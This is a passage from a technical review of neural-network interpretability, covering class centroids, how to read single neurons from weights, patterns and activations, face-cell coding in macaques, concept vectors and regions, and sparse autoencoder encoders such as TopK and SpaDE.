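"Sparse" here means that only a few rivals matter for each class. In DINOv3 7B, comparing each class with only six rivals gives an accuracy within 3 percentage points of the full thousand-way comparison. The top rivals usually make sense. For "leopard" they include snow leopard, jaguar and cheetah. For "flute" they include panpipe, oboe and stage, the last because flutes and stages appear together in photographs. The next-word models have more rivals per class. In Qwen3-8B, it takes about 34 rivals to cover the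 strongest competitor in 90% of cases, compared with 14 in DINOv3 7B.

This sparsity differs from that of a sparse autoencoder, in which most features are zero on any one input. In Avidan and colleagues' study, each input has a score for every class, but most of those scores have no chance of being the highest. The few directions that matter also differ from class to class, so covering all the classes still takes many directions.

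A more accurate network can have looser clusters. In the Qwen3 family, accuracy rose from 41% in the smallest model to 57% in the largest, while the average class radius grew from 1.98 to 2.20. The larger models did better because less of the variation within each class pointed towards rival classes.

In 93% of DINOv3 7B's classes, examples varied more along their own class's centroid direction than along any other class's. This is consistent with the centroid direction representing intensity, or how much of what defines the class a photograph shows. The pattern would be surprising if examples simply clustered around a point.

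### From a layer's geometry to a neuron

None of these centroid results shows what a single hidden neuron responds to. Suppose two classes have mean activations of (3, 4) and (4, −3) in a layer of two neurons. Rotating the layer's activations can turn these means into (5, 0) and (0, −5). All the distances and dot products stay the same, so centroid classification works equally well, and the network's output is also unchanged if the next layer's weights rotate to match. But the first neuron's average changes from 3 to 5 for the first class and from 4 to 0 for the second.

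Neural collapse and harmonic loss concern individual weight vectors only in the output layer, where the designer has already assigned each neuron a class. For hidden neurons, the evidence comes from the feature-averaging theorem and Krotov and Hopfield's weight patterns. Both indicate that ordinary ReLU neurons tend to combine several kinds of input, and that learning one prototype per neuron requires something extra, such as finer labels or a sharper activation function. A network can therefore have a clear prototype for every class in its last layer while its hidden neurons each respond to a mixture of classes.

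## Interpreting one neuron from its weights and activations

To find out what a single neuron responds to, one can inspect its weights (the template reading), the inputs that produce its largest activations (the intensity reading), or the inputs that produce activations near zero (the distance reading). All three methods can mislead, even when the neuron performs its task perfectly.

### Weights that cancel interference

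Suppose a neuron has to recover a signal s from two inputs. The first input contains the signal plus some interference d, and the second contains only the interference:

x = s(1, 0) + d(1, 1) = (s + d, d).

The weights (1, −1) recover the signal s exactly, because (s + d) − d = s. The second input contains only the interference d, and its weight cancels the d in the first input. The template reading would instead describe this neuron as detecting a positive first input and an equally large negative second input.

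In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe recordings of brain activity in which one electrode might pick up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, while another picks up only the heartbeat. They call the weights that extract the brain signal, (1, −1), its filter. The signal's pattern, (1, 0), is the strength with which it appears in each input. They warn that a surgeon who used a filter to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the tissue that should be removed.

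Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues applied the distinction to artificial neurons in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017). They pointed out that the interference largely determines the direction of the weights. If the interference in the example changes from (1, 1) to (1, 2), the weights must change to (1, −0.5), even though the signal's pattern is still (1, 0). If the pattern instead changes to (0, 1) and the interference stays at (1, 1), the weights only change sign, to (−1, 1).

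Weights and pattern agree in some cases. For example, if the only interference is random noise of equal strength in every direction, no choice of weights can cancel it, and the shortest weight vector that recovers the signal points along the pattern.

### Recovering the pattern from data

The weights alone do not determine the pattern, but the weights and a sample of inputs do. Haufe and colleagues proved a general formula, which for a single neuron becomes

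a = cov(x, z) / var(z) = Σw / (wᵀΣw).

Here a is the pattern, cov(x, z) is the vector of covariances between each input and the pre-activation z, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Each entry of a is the average change in one input that accompanies an increase of 1 in z.

Suppose s and d in the example vary independently, with variances of 1 and 4. The two inputs then have variances of 5 and 4, and their covariance is 4. Multiplying this covariance matrix by the weights (1, −1) gives (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0). Dividing by the variance of z, which is 1, gives the pattern (1, 0). This is correct because s contributes only to the first input.

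Haufe and colleagues also described two bell-shaped classes with means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first input's mean differs between them. Within each class, the inputs have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the uninformative input gets twice the weight. In a sample, the correlation with the class label was 0.83 for the first input, 0.04 for the second and 0.92 for the weighted sum. The formula gives a pattern proportional to (1.02 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (0.42, 0), which correctly has a value of zero for the second input.

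The weights are proportional to the pattern for any weight direction only if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances. In an earlier example, the inputs were uncorrelated with variances of 4 and 1, the class means were (4, 1) and (0, 0), and the weights were (1, 1). The formula recovers the direction (4, 1), which is the difference between the means.

Researchers routinely use this correction when analyzing brain scans. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, for instance, multiplies its classifiers' weights by the covariance matrix before interpreting them.

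The pattern also has a weakness, because it includes inputs that merely accompany the signal. Suppose a neuron has weights (1, 0), and its second input is usually a noisy copy of the first. The pattern is (1, 1), yet changing the second input has no effect on the neuron. An analyst therefore needs the weights to predict the effect of an intervention and the pattern to describe the inputs that go with a large output.

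### Weights and patterns in an image network

Kindermans and colleagues adjusted the formula for ReLU neurons. A ReLU discards every negative pre-activation, so the weights have to cancel only the interference that occurs in the active region. The pattern for that region is

a₊ = v / (w·v), where v = E₊[xz] − E₊[x]E[z].

E₊ is an average over inputs in the active region, and E is an average over all inputs.

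They tested three estimates of the signal on every neuron of VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs. One used the weights as the signal's direction, another used the ordinary pattern, and the last used separate patterns for the active and inactive regions. They then subtracted each estimate from the neuron's input and measured how well a linear formula could predict the pre-activation from the remainder, since a good estimate should leave little to predict.

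The weights did fairly well in the first layer, so the template reading is a reasonable approximation there. In higher layers, they did little better than random directions. Both kinds of pattern did much better, partly because their formulas remove exactly the kind of correlation that the test measures. This makes their result less informative than the poor result for the weights.

A test on whole images gave a more mixed result. Kindermans and colleagues used each method to rank 9-by-9-pixel patches by importance, then replaced the patches with their average colour, starting with the highest-ranked. If the ranking is good, the network's confidence in its original answer should fall quickly. It fell fastest, by a large margin, with the separate patterns for ReLU. The ordinary pattern did worse than the weights and beat only a random ordering, so the linear formula may not improve on the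 weights in a deep ReLU network.

### Why the strongest input is an exaggeration

Feature visualization relies on activation maximization, which usually means changing an artificial input step by step to raise the neuron's output. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) applied this method to the language model BERT and compared the resulting vectors with those for real words. According to the paper, the method's underlying assumption is that the maximizing input shows what kind of information the neuron encodes.

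This assumption holds for a Gaussian distance neuron centred on a cluster's mean, because the search ends at a typical input. With a linear neuron, the search never ends unless the analyst sets a limit.

One option is to fix the input's length. The input that maximizes the signal then points along the weights, which can be a very unusual direction for the data. In the interference example, the inputs have a root-mean-square length of 3, and the maximizing input of that length is (2.12, −2.12). Its signal is 2.12 + 2.12 = 4.24, which is 4.24 standard deviations above average. If the signal follows a bell curve, fewer than one input in 80,000 has a signal that strong. Inputs with an ordinary signal of 1 average (1, 0), which points in a different direction.

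For images, it is also natural to limit each pixel to values between 0 and 1. The maximizing image then has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative. A pixel with a weight of 0.01 is as bright as one with a weight of 3, although it contributes only 1/300 as much to the output.

Choosing the strongest examples from real data avoids impossible inputs but still favours extreme ones. Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 sentences contain some concept, and the neuron's pre-activations follow a bell curve with a mean of 4 for those sentences and 0 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The strongest example will typically have a pre-activation of about 7.2, and nearly all of the top ten will be above 6, compared with an average of 4 for sentences that contain the concept.

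### One neuron, several meanings

A neuron's strongest examples can also depend on which texts the analyst searches. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections of text through BERT. They treated each of the 768 numbers in the model's final summary of a sentence as a neuron, and listed the ten sentences that produced the highest values for each neuron.

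Neuron 221 seemed easy to interpret, but the sentences that activated it most followed a different pattern in each dataset. Those from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, and those from a collection of novels described people taking objects out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

Annotators examined lists of ten sentences to find out how common this was. They knew which collection each list came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or a random selection.

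| Source of the ten sentences | Lists examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

A random direction here is a weighted sum of all 768 numbers with arbitrary weights. These sums produced patterns as often as the neurons did, so a pattern in a neuron's top examples is no evidence that the neuron is special. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections.

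Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion partly to the annotators, some of whom found patterns much more readily than others, and partly to how sentences are arranged in BERT's 768-dimensional space. The four collections occupy different regions, which a linear classifier could separate with high accuracy, and similar sentences lie close together within each region. In each collection, the sentences farthest along a given direction therefore often come from the same small neighbourhood and resemble one another, but that neighbourhood differs between collections.

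This can happen because differences parallel to a linear neuron's hyperplane don't affect its activation. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared every pair of collections for every neuron and found that the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in 38% of cases. So sentences with about the same activation could have unrelated meanings.

Unusual sentences also appeared on many neurons' top-ten lists. The 1% of Quora questions with the greatest average distance from the others filled 48% of all the places on these lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted when the researchers left out these outliers, so outliers cannot be its only cause.

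### Activation levels between the extremes

An analyst can learn more by examining the whole range of activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into fifths, from lowest to highest, and counted how often each of 915 common words and symbols appeared in each fifth. They recorded a trend if the count rose every time, or fell every time, from one fifth to the next. By chance, this should happen for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs.

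Within a single collection, between 23% and 30% of pairs showed a trend. Only 1.9% did so in all four, but the probability of this happening by chance is below one in a million. Some of BERT's neurons therefore have a consistent relation to certain words in every kind of text tested.

The trends were about equally likely to rise or fall. The word "quick", for example, became less common among Quora questions as the activation of neuron 275 increased. For neurons like these, which have no ReLU and can take negative values, the lowest activations can be as informative as the highest.

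That finding does not support the distance reading, under which a word should be most common near the hyperplane and become rarer on both sides. If a word instead becomes more common in one direction, its counts should rise or fall at every step. But the study counted only such one-way trends, so it would have missed any word that peaked in the middle.

The meaning of a given activation depends on how common the concept is, even for a good detector. In the example with 100,000 sentences, Bayes' rule gives the share of sentences at each activation level that contain the concept, which is the detector's specificity at that level.

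| Pre-activation z | Share that contain the concept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 97% |
| 5 | 99.9% |

If the neuron has a ReLU and any positive output counts as a detection, the specificity is only about 2%, because half of the 99,000 sentences without the concept also have positive pre-activations. The neuron would look like a perfect detector from its top ten examples, but they would give no information about the range from 2 to 4, where specificity rises from 1% to 97% and almost half of the sentences with the concept lie.

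Specificity does not always keep rising with activation. Suppose a different concept occurs in 10% of sentences, again with a mean pre-activation of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, while the other sentences have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. About 45% of sentences at z = 4 then contain the concept, but only 0.4% do at z = 8, so the top examples would almost never contain it.

### Looking near zero

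Under the distance reading, an analyst looks for inputs that put z close to zero. Oursland wrote in his first paper that finding each neuron's mean input, which he described as its ideal input, would reveal the feature the neuron recognizes.

Averaging the inputs with the smallest |z|, where z is the pre-activation, can produce a point that resembles none of them, because inputs near a hyperplane can lie anywhere along it. Suppose a neuron with weights (3, 4) and bias −5 receives two equally large clusters of inputs, one around (3, −1) and the other around (−1, 2). Both clusters have pre-activations near zero. Their average, (1, 0.5), is also on the hyperplane but resembles neither cluster.

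Many unrelated inputs will also have z near zero by chance. Suppose 5% of inputs belong to a cluster centred on the hyperplane, and z has a standard deviation of 1 within the cluster, as Oursland's derivation requires. Suppose also that z has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 25 across the remaining inputs. About 53% of the inputs with |z| below 1 then belong to the cluster. If the cluster contains only 1% of inputs, that share falls to 18%.

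A histogram of z is a better starting point than a list of inputs. A narrow spike at zero suggests that the hyperplane runs through a cluster, and a dip there suggests a gap between groups. Even a spike could come from several clusters, so the analyst still has to check whether the inputs in it resemble one another.

A ReLU outputs zero both for an input just short of the active region and for one far from it, so the activation alone does not distinguish them. The analyst can tell them apart by recording the pre-activations, but later layers receive the same zero from this neuron in both cases. Any difference between the two inputs can affect the network's answer only through other neurons.

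Oursland noted that treating zero as the strongest signal conflicts with sparse output layers, because it would be illogical for most outputs to have the strongest signal. One remedy he suggested is the activation function ReLU(c − |z|), where c is a fixed bound. With c = 3, the output is 3 on the hyperplane and falls to zero at z = ±3, so an output of zero would mean no match. The active region becomes a slab between two parallel hyperplanes, which excludes more inputs than a half-space does but still extends forever.

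### Three tests

An analyst can also choose an input, change it systematically and record how the neuron responds. The table gives the expected results for a linear neuron's pre-activation, the absolute value of that pre-activation, and a Gaussian distance neuron.

| Change to the input | Linear neuron, z | Absolute value, \|z\| | Gaussian distance neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary its length | Changes at a constant rate | Falls to zero at the hyperplane, then rises | Peaks at the point nearest the centre |
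| Move it parallel to the hyperplane | No change | No change | Peaks at the point nearest the centre |
| Move it away from the supposed prototype | Rises in some directions and falls in the opposite ones | Rises or stays level in every direction | Falls in every direction |

For the Gaussian neuron, the second test uses the hyperplane of the linear neuron it is being compared with. In the last test, the supposed prototype is the Gaussian neuron's centre or a point on the absolute-value neuron's hyperplane.

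Doubling the input (3, 4) in the first section's example raised the linear neuron's pre-activation but reduced the Gaussian neuron's output almost to zero. Varying the length is less useful if a network normalizes its vectors, because the neuron never receives inputs of other lengths in practice. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that BERT's sentence vectors mostly had lengths around 14, and that making the lengths equal generally didn't change the top sentences. It would be hard to tell whether those neurons respond to a direction or to a nearby point.

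Moving the input parallel to the hyperplane distinguishes linear neurons from true distance neurons, but it cannot show whether a linear neuron should be read as measuring intensity or distance. Both z and |z| stay constant because they depend on the input only through w·x.

To test whether a neuron has a preferred point, an analyst has to move the input away from the supposed prototype in many directions. A drop in pre-activation along one direction is not enough, because a linear neuron's pre-activation also falls when the input moves against the weights. The test is informative only if the analyst chose the prototype for an independent reason, such as its being the mean of a cluster.

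An artificial neuron's formula already determines the results of all these tests on its immediate inputs, so no experiment is needed to show, for example, that w·x is linear. The tests are useful when the formula is unknown or too complicated to interpret, as with biological neurons, or with a neuron in a deep layer when the experimenter changes the network's original input.

### Cells that respond to faces

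Face patches are areas of the macaque brain that contain neurons that respond much more to faces than to other objects. Neuroscientists have debated whether these cells measure features or match stored faces, which Cao (2025) describes as feature-based and exemplar-based models. In the axis-based version of the feature-based model, a cell's activity changes steadily along one direction in a space of possible faces. In exemplar-based models, highly selective cells represent particular identities.

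In *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009) varied the geometry of facial features and found that most of the cells' responses formed a ramp, which is evidence for steady change. In *The code for facial identity in the primate brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) then tested the axis model in a 50-dimensional space.

They built this space from photographs of 200 faces. They marked 58 points on each photograph, such as the corners of the eyes, to describe the face's shape. After they warped every face to the average shape, the remaining differences were in appearance, such as skin tone and texture. Shape and appearance each varied along many dimensions, so they kept the 25 main dimensions of each and generated 2,000 artificial faces as random points in the resulting space.

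Two monkeys looked at the faces while the researchers recorded from 205 cells, 106 in the middle face patches and 99 in an anterior patch called AM. Each face appeared for 150 milliseconds, three to five times per cell. For each cell, the researchers averaged the faces that made it fire to find its preferred direction in face space. This average resembles Haufe and colleagues' pattern because it reflects which features accompany a strong response. It would also match the direction of a linear cell's weights if the features were uncorrelated and equally variable.

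Cells had ramp-shaped responses along the preferred direction, firing least for extreme faces at one end and most for extreme faces at the other. A cell that matched a stored face within the tested range should instead have fired most for that face and less for faces on either side.

Changing faces at right angles to the preferred direction was a more demanding test. For each AM cell, Chang and Tsao generated 2,000 random directions perpendicular to the preferred one within the 25 appearance dimensions. They averaged the cell's responses along the 300 directions in which the faces varied most, and the average was almost flat. An exemplar model predicts that responses fall in every direction, which would still show up in the average, although averaging could hide a rise in some directions and a fall in others. The researchers also designed faces that looked drastically different but should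 have had the same effect on a given cell, and single cells responded to them identically.

This was true even of cells that seemed to recognize individuals. Some AM cells respond to only a few people's faces, at any head angle, and researchers had thought they were exemplar cells. A linear neuron with a high threshold behaves the same way, because only a few faces lie far enough along its axis to activate it.

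Chang and Tsao also worked backwards from the responses to the face the monkey had seen. They fitted a linear formula to 1,999 faces and used it to estimate the features of the remaining face. With all the cells combined, this estimate identified the correct face out of 40 about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance.

The experiments are stronger evidence against a stored face in the middle of the tested range than against one far outside it. A distance neuron with a very distant centre has an almost flat boundary near the data, so its responses would also rise steadily in one direction and barely change in the others. But such a centre would lie beyond any realistic face and could not serve as a prototype. The test faces were artificial, and the model that generated them also supplied the coordinates used to analyse the responses, which may have favoured that model.

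### Later challenges to the single-axis account

In a commentary on *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Rossion and Taubert (2017) rejected the claim that the study had cracked the code for recognizing individual faces. They argued that the idea of one cell per face was a straw man, because earlier work had already proposed that many cells represent a face together. That objection applies only to the most extreme alternative. Chang and Tsao also cited published models in which cells respond in a graded way to faces similar to a stored one, and flat responses are evidence against those models too.

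Another limitation, which *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* points out, was that researchers had tested the axis model only with unfamiliar faces, although recognizing someone usually means recognizing a familiar face. The paper writes the model as r = c·f + c₀, where r is the cell's response, f lists the features, c gives the preferred axis and c₀ is a constant. This is the formula for a linear neuron's pre-activation.

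Evidence from people is less uniform. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* reports axis coding in 41% of the visually responsive recording channels in the left fusiform gyrus, an area on the underside of the brain, and 44% of those in the right. Both shares are far above chance, but most channels did not meet the criterion for axis coding.

The most serious challenge came from Tsao's own laboratory. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a face cell uses the same axis for faces and for other objects. They showed three monkeys 1,525 photographs of faces and 1,392 of objects, and recorded from 310 cells in a middle face patch and 153 in AM. They described each image by 60 features derived from an artificial image network, then fitted one axis to each cell's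 responses to faces and another to its responses to objects.

If each cell had a fixed set of weights, the two axes should have been similar. But in the middle patch they were essentially uncorrelated, and the axis fitted to faces explained none of the variation in responses to objects. As a check, Shi and colleagues applied the same analysis to artificial neurons that had a single axis by construction, and the analysis correctly produced correlated axes.

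Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, a cell's face axis pointed roughly the same way as its object axis, which favours faces over other objects. The face axis then reversed direction in the two main dimensions of the feature space, while the object axis remained stable, and cells began to respond to finer details that distinguish one face from another. The reversal was clear in 62% of the cells in the middle patch and 57% of those in AM.

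Chang and Tsao had used responses from 50 to 300 milliseconds, which would have combined the periods before and after the switch. A linear formula could still describe most of these cells at a given moment and for a given kind of image, but its weights would have to change. A feature that increased a cell's firing at 90 milliseconds could reduce it at 130, so the same firing rate could indicate opposite values of the feature at those two times.

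## Concepts as directions or as regions of activation space

A network's own neurons may not correspond to the concepts an analyst wants to find, so many researchers build their own detectors, which take a layer's activations as input. Like neurons, these detectors can treat a concept as a direction in activation space or as a region of it, but the analyst chooses which.

### Concept vectors and concept regions

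Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, treat concepts as directions. The analyst collects inputs that contain a concept, such as photographs with stripes, and inputs that do not. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations for the two sets, and uses its weight vector as the concept vector. To test whether stripes affect the network's score for "zebra", the analyst takes the dot product of this vector with the gradient of the score. A positive result means that a small move in the direction of stripes raises the score.

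Representing a concept as a direction works only if a hyperplane can separate the activations of examples with the concept from those of examples without it. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) drops that requirement by comparing a new activation vector with the examples' activations. In the simplest version, each vector's score is its average similarity to examples with the concept minus its average similarity to examples without it. The concept's region is where this score is positive. If similarity is a Gaussian function of distance, the score is the output of a radial basis function network with a centre at every example.

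Suppose the concept's examples are at (0, 0) and the other examples are at (3, 0) and (−3, 0). No line separates them, because the concept's examples lie between the others. Let the similarity at distance r be exp(−r²/2), and let a point's score be its average similarity to the concept's examples minus its average similarity to the other examples. The score is then 0.99 at (0, 0) and −0.49 at each of the other two points.

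Crabbé and van der Schaar reported that their regions captured the distribution of concepts in activation space better than concept vectors did, and that the resulting explanations agreed better with human annotations. But a region does not give a single direction for adding the concept to an input. In the example, an activation vector at (3, 0) has to move left to reach the region, and one at (−3, 0) has to move right.

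Regions also fit meaningless labels more easily than directions do. A hyperplane can reliably separate only a limited number of randomly labelled points, given by Cover's count, but sufficiently narrow Gaussians can separate any number of distinct points in any number of dimensions. A region is therefore evidence of a concept only if it also classifies new examples correctly.

### Separators and class means

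Another way to find a concept's direction is to take the average activation vector for inputs with the concept, μ₁, and subtract the average for inputs without it, μ₀. This direction generally differs from a trained separator's, for the same reason that a neuron's filter differs from its pattern.

Suppose a concept adds 2 to a layer's first activation and leaves the second unchanged. Both activations have a variance of 1, and something unrelated to the concept gives them a correlation of 0.8. The difference between the means is (2, 0), which equals the concept's effect. The best separator's weights are proportional to (1, −0.8). If the two classes are normally distributed and equally common, the separator classifies 95% of examples correctly, compared with 84% for a classifier that uses the difference between the means. But the separator's direction is 39° away from the concept's effect.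 Moving an activation vector far enough along it to add 2 to the first activation would also subtract 1.6 from the second.

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) makes this argument about concept vectors and proposes using patterns instead. For a yes-or-no label t, the pattern is cov(x, t)/var(t), which equals μ₁ − μ₀. Its experiments used three families of image network and included X-rays of children's hands, photographs of skin lesions, and images of artificial birds. The pattern-based vectors matched the true concept directions more closely and worked better for correcting networks that had learned to rely on accidental features of their training images.

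A difference between class means, like a neuron's pattern, includes anything that tends to accompany the concept. If 90% of the striped photographs and 10% of the others show grass, the vector for stripes contains 80% of whatever grass adds to the activations. A separator can learn to ignore grass if enough examples show stripes without grass or grass without stripes. Separators are therefore often better for detecting a concept, while class means are often better for describing or changing it if the examples are well matched.

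### How a sparse autoencoder works

Both methods need labelled examples, so they can find only concepts that the analyst already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its detectors without labels. Researchers usually call its hidden neurons features, and an SAE typically has several times as many features as its input has dimensions.

1. The SAE receives a layer's activation vector, x, and may first subtract a learned centre from it.
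2. The encoder computes a pre-activation for each feature, zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ.
3. An activation function turns most of these values into zero. The rest are the features' activations, aᵢ.
4. The decoder multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's own direction, adds up the results and adds a bias. The total, x̂, is the reconstruction.
5. Training adjusts the weights to reduce ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …). The second term penalizes activity, and a larger λ leaves fewer features active.

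Suppose three features have the weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each with a bias of −1. The input (3, 1) gives pre-activations of 2, 0 and 1.6, so two features are active. If each feature's decoder direction equals its weight vector, the reconstruction is 2(1, 0) + 1.6(0.6, 0.8) = (2.96, 1.28).

This design's decoder represents concepts as directions, since each feature contributes a multiple of a fixed vector. The encoder's activation function separately determines which inputs turn a feature on. Oursland's network has no decoder.

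The common activation functions are ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK. JumpReLU outputs the pre-activation unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold, and zero otherwise. TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the others to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty.

### Concepts that one feature can isolate

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, asked when a single feature can be active on all of a concept's inputs and on nothing else. A ReLU feature is active on a half-space, so a hyperplane must be able to separate the concept from everything else. The same is true of JumpReLU, whose threshold only shifts the hyperplane.

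Under TopK with k = 1 and no biases, a feature is active where its dot product with the input is larger than any other feature's. Doubling the input doubles all the dot products, so the same feature stays active, and each active region is a cone that starts at the origin. Larger values of k produce unions of such cones. Without biases, TopK can therefore separate concepts that lie in different directions, but not one at (1, 0) from another at (3, 0). With the biases that make a linear output layer choose the nearest weight vector, it could separate these two concepts as well.

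The fixed k is a further restriction. A concept whose examples vary in many independent ways needs more features than one whose examples vary in only a few, but TopK gives both the same number.

Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative called SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder), in which each feature has a prototype pᵢ. It computes

yᵢ = −λ‖x − pᵢ‖², and then aᵢ = max(0, yᵢ − ȳ + 1/m),

where m is the number of active features and ȳ is the average of their y values. The second step is the sparsemax function. It makes the activations add up to 1 and gives zero to features whose prototypes are too far away compared with the others.

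Suppose an input's squared distances to three prototypes are 1, 1.5 and 4. With λ = 1, the activations are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. With λ = 4, they are 1, 0 and 0, so a larger λ again leaves fewer features active. A training penalty on the squared distances to active prototypes also pulls those prototypes towards the data.

| Encoder | A feature's active region | What must separate a concept from the rest | Active features per input |
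|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | Half-space | One hyperplane | Varies |
| TopK | Union of cones | Angle | At most k |
| SpaDE | Area nearer to its prototype than to most others | Distance | Varies |

SpaDE's largest activations mark the prototypes closest to the input, so a small activation does not mean a good match. But an activation can be large even when the input is far from every prototype, because the activations always add up to 1. For example, with prototypes at (0, 0) and (2, 0) and λ = 1, the inputs (−100, 0) and (0, 0) both give the first feature an activation of 1.

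Sparsemax depends only on the differences between squared distances, so ‖x‖² cancels, as it did in the comparison of two prototypes. Hindupur and colleagues proved that SpaDE is equivalent to a layer of ReLU neurons whose weights and biases change with the set of active features. While that set stays the same, every feature's activation is a linear function of the input.

### How SpaDE performed

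The first experiment used six round clusters in a plane, spaced 60° apart around the origin, with their centres alternately one and three units from it. Each inner cluster lies inside the triangle formed by the three outer ones, so any half-plane that contains it also contains at least one outer cluster.

Hindupur and colleagues scored each feature by its F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the inputs activating it that belong to the concept) and recall (the share of the concept's inputs that activate it). A perfect score is 1. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 for an outer cluster but at most 0.5 for an inner one, although a half-plane containing the inner cluster and just one outer cluster would have scored 0.67. TopK was mediocre on both, even though the six clusters lie in different directions. SpaDE scored 1 on both.

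A second experiment tested the effect of a fixed k. Five clusters in a 128-dimensional space varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of the variation within a cluster only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. The other three encoders used more features for clusters with more dimensions.

The researchers then trained small transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar and looked for features that matched parts of speech. SpaDE had features with an F1 of 1, and the ReLU and JumpReLU features scored lower. If anything, the comparison favored the other encoders, because the researchers reported those encoders' best results over many settings but kept SpaDE's settings from the earlier experiments. On activations from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, SpaDE also had the best features for all ten classes of photograph. Its F1 was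 1 for four of them (tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump).

These scores counted any activation above 0.000001 as a detection, which penalizes a ReLU feature that is weakly active on many inputs but strongly active only on the concept. A higher threshold might have narrowed the gap on photographs, but it could not have helped with the inner clusters, because no half-plane can isolate them.

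Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that SpaDE can split a concept into overly specialized pieces and that it assumes Euclidean distance separates concepts. Their experiments covered only concepts that exclude one another, such as photographs of a tench and photographs of a church. They presented SpaDE as an example of fitting an encoder to the data and did not claim that it was the best encoder.

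### Combining half-spaces

A concept that no single half-space can isolate may still be the overlap of several. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a set of examples and ask when a group of ReLU features are all active on exactly those examples.

Their conditions use the convex hull, which is the smallest convex region that contains a set of points. For a finite set of examples:

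- A single feature can isolate a concept if and only if the convex hull of the concept's examples does not touch the convex hull of all the other examples.
- A group of features can isolate a concept if and only if the convex hull of the concept's examples contains none of the other examples.

The inner clusters in Hindupur and colleagues' experiment fail the first condition but meet the second, apart from stray points. Three half-planes can intersect to form a triangle around one of these clusters. Each half-plane also contains other clusters, so each of the three features looks muddled on its own, even though together they define the concept precisely. But suppose the concept is "extreme temperature" and the activations for cold, mild and hot lie in that order on a straight line. The convex hull of cold and hot then includes mild, so any group of ReLU features that are all active on both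 cold and hot will also be active on mild.

Half-spaces are an inefficient way to enclose a rounded region. For a smooth convex region in r dimensions, Zhang and colleagues show that the error of the best fit with m features is at most proportional to m^(−2/(r−1)). In two dimensions, doubling the number of features divides this bound by 4. Halving the bound takes 32 times as many features in 11 dimensions and about 10¹⁵ times as many in 101 dimensions.

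These theorems show only that suitable features exist for some choice of weights, so Zhang and colleagues also measured what trained SAEs learned.

| Concept | Encoder | F1 of the best single feature | F1 of the best group | Features in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounded cluster | ReLU | 0.405 | 0.887 | 7 |
| Surrounded cluster | TopK | 0.441 | 0.958 | 3 |
| Cluster on the edge | ReLU | 0.475 | 0.996 | 3 |
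| Photographs of tench | ReLU | 0.446 | 0.768 | 5 |
| One-star reviews | ReLU | 0.541 | 0.590 | 3 |

The third row shows that training may not find a solution even when one exists. A single feature could isolate the cluster on the edge, and in some of the trained SAEs one did, but this SAE needed three. Needing several features for a concept is therefore not evidence about the concept's shape. A concept that one feature captures may not have a simple shape either. Across both encoders, 12 of the 15 concepts got their best score from a single TopK feature, but a TopK feature's active region depends on competition with other features, so it need not be simple.

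Larger groups are not always better. Each additional feature can exclude some wrong inputs, but it can also exclude examples of the concept.

SAE features matched human concepts poorly in one language model. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using tokens (words and word fragments the model processes) grouped by first letter. For each letter, they considered the features active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it and chose the one active on the fewest tokens overall. Only 5% of the chosen features roughly matched their letter. The feature for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and such features generally seemed to detect a letter somewhere near the start of a token.

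### A half-space on a curve

A single half-space can detect one small range of values if the activations lie on a curve. Suppose a layer represents a repeating quantity, such as the time of day, as a point on a circle, x = (cos θ, sin θ). A ReLU neuron with weights (1, 0) and bias −0.8 has the pre-activation cos θ − 0.8. It is active when cos θ is above 0.8, or when θ is within about 37° of 0.

| Angle θ | Pre-activation z | ReLU output | Distance from (1, 0) |
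|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 20° | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 37° | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 60° | −0.30 | 0 | 1 |
| 180° | −1.80 | 0 | 2 |

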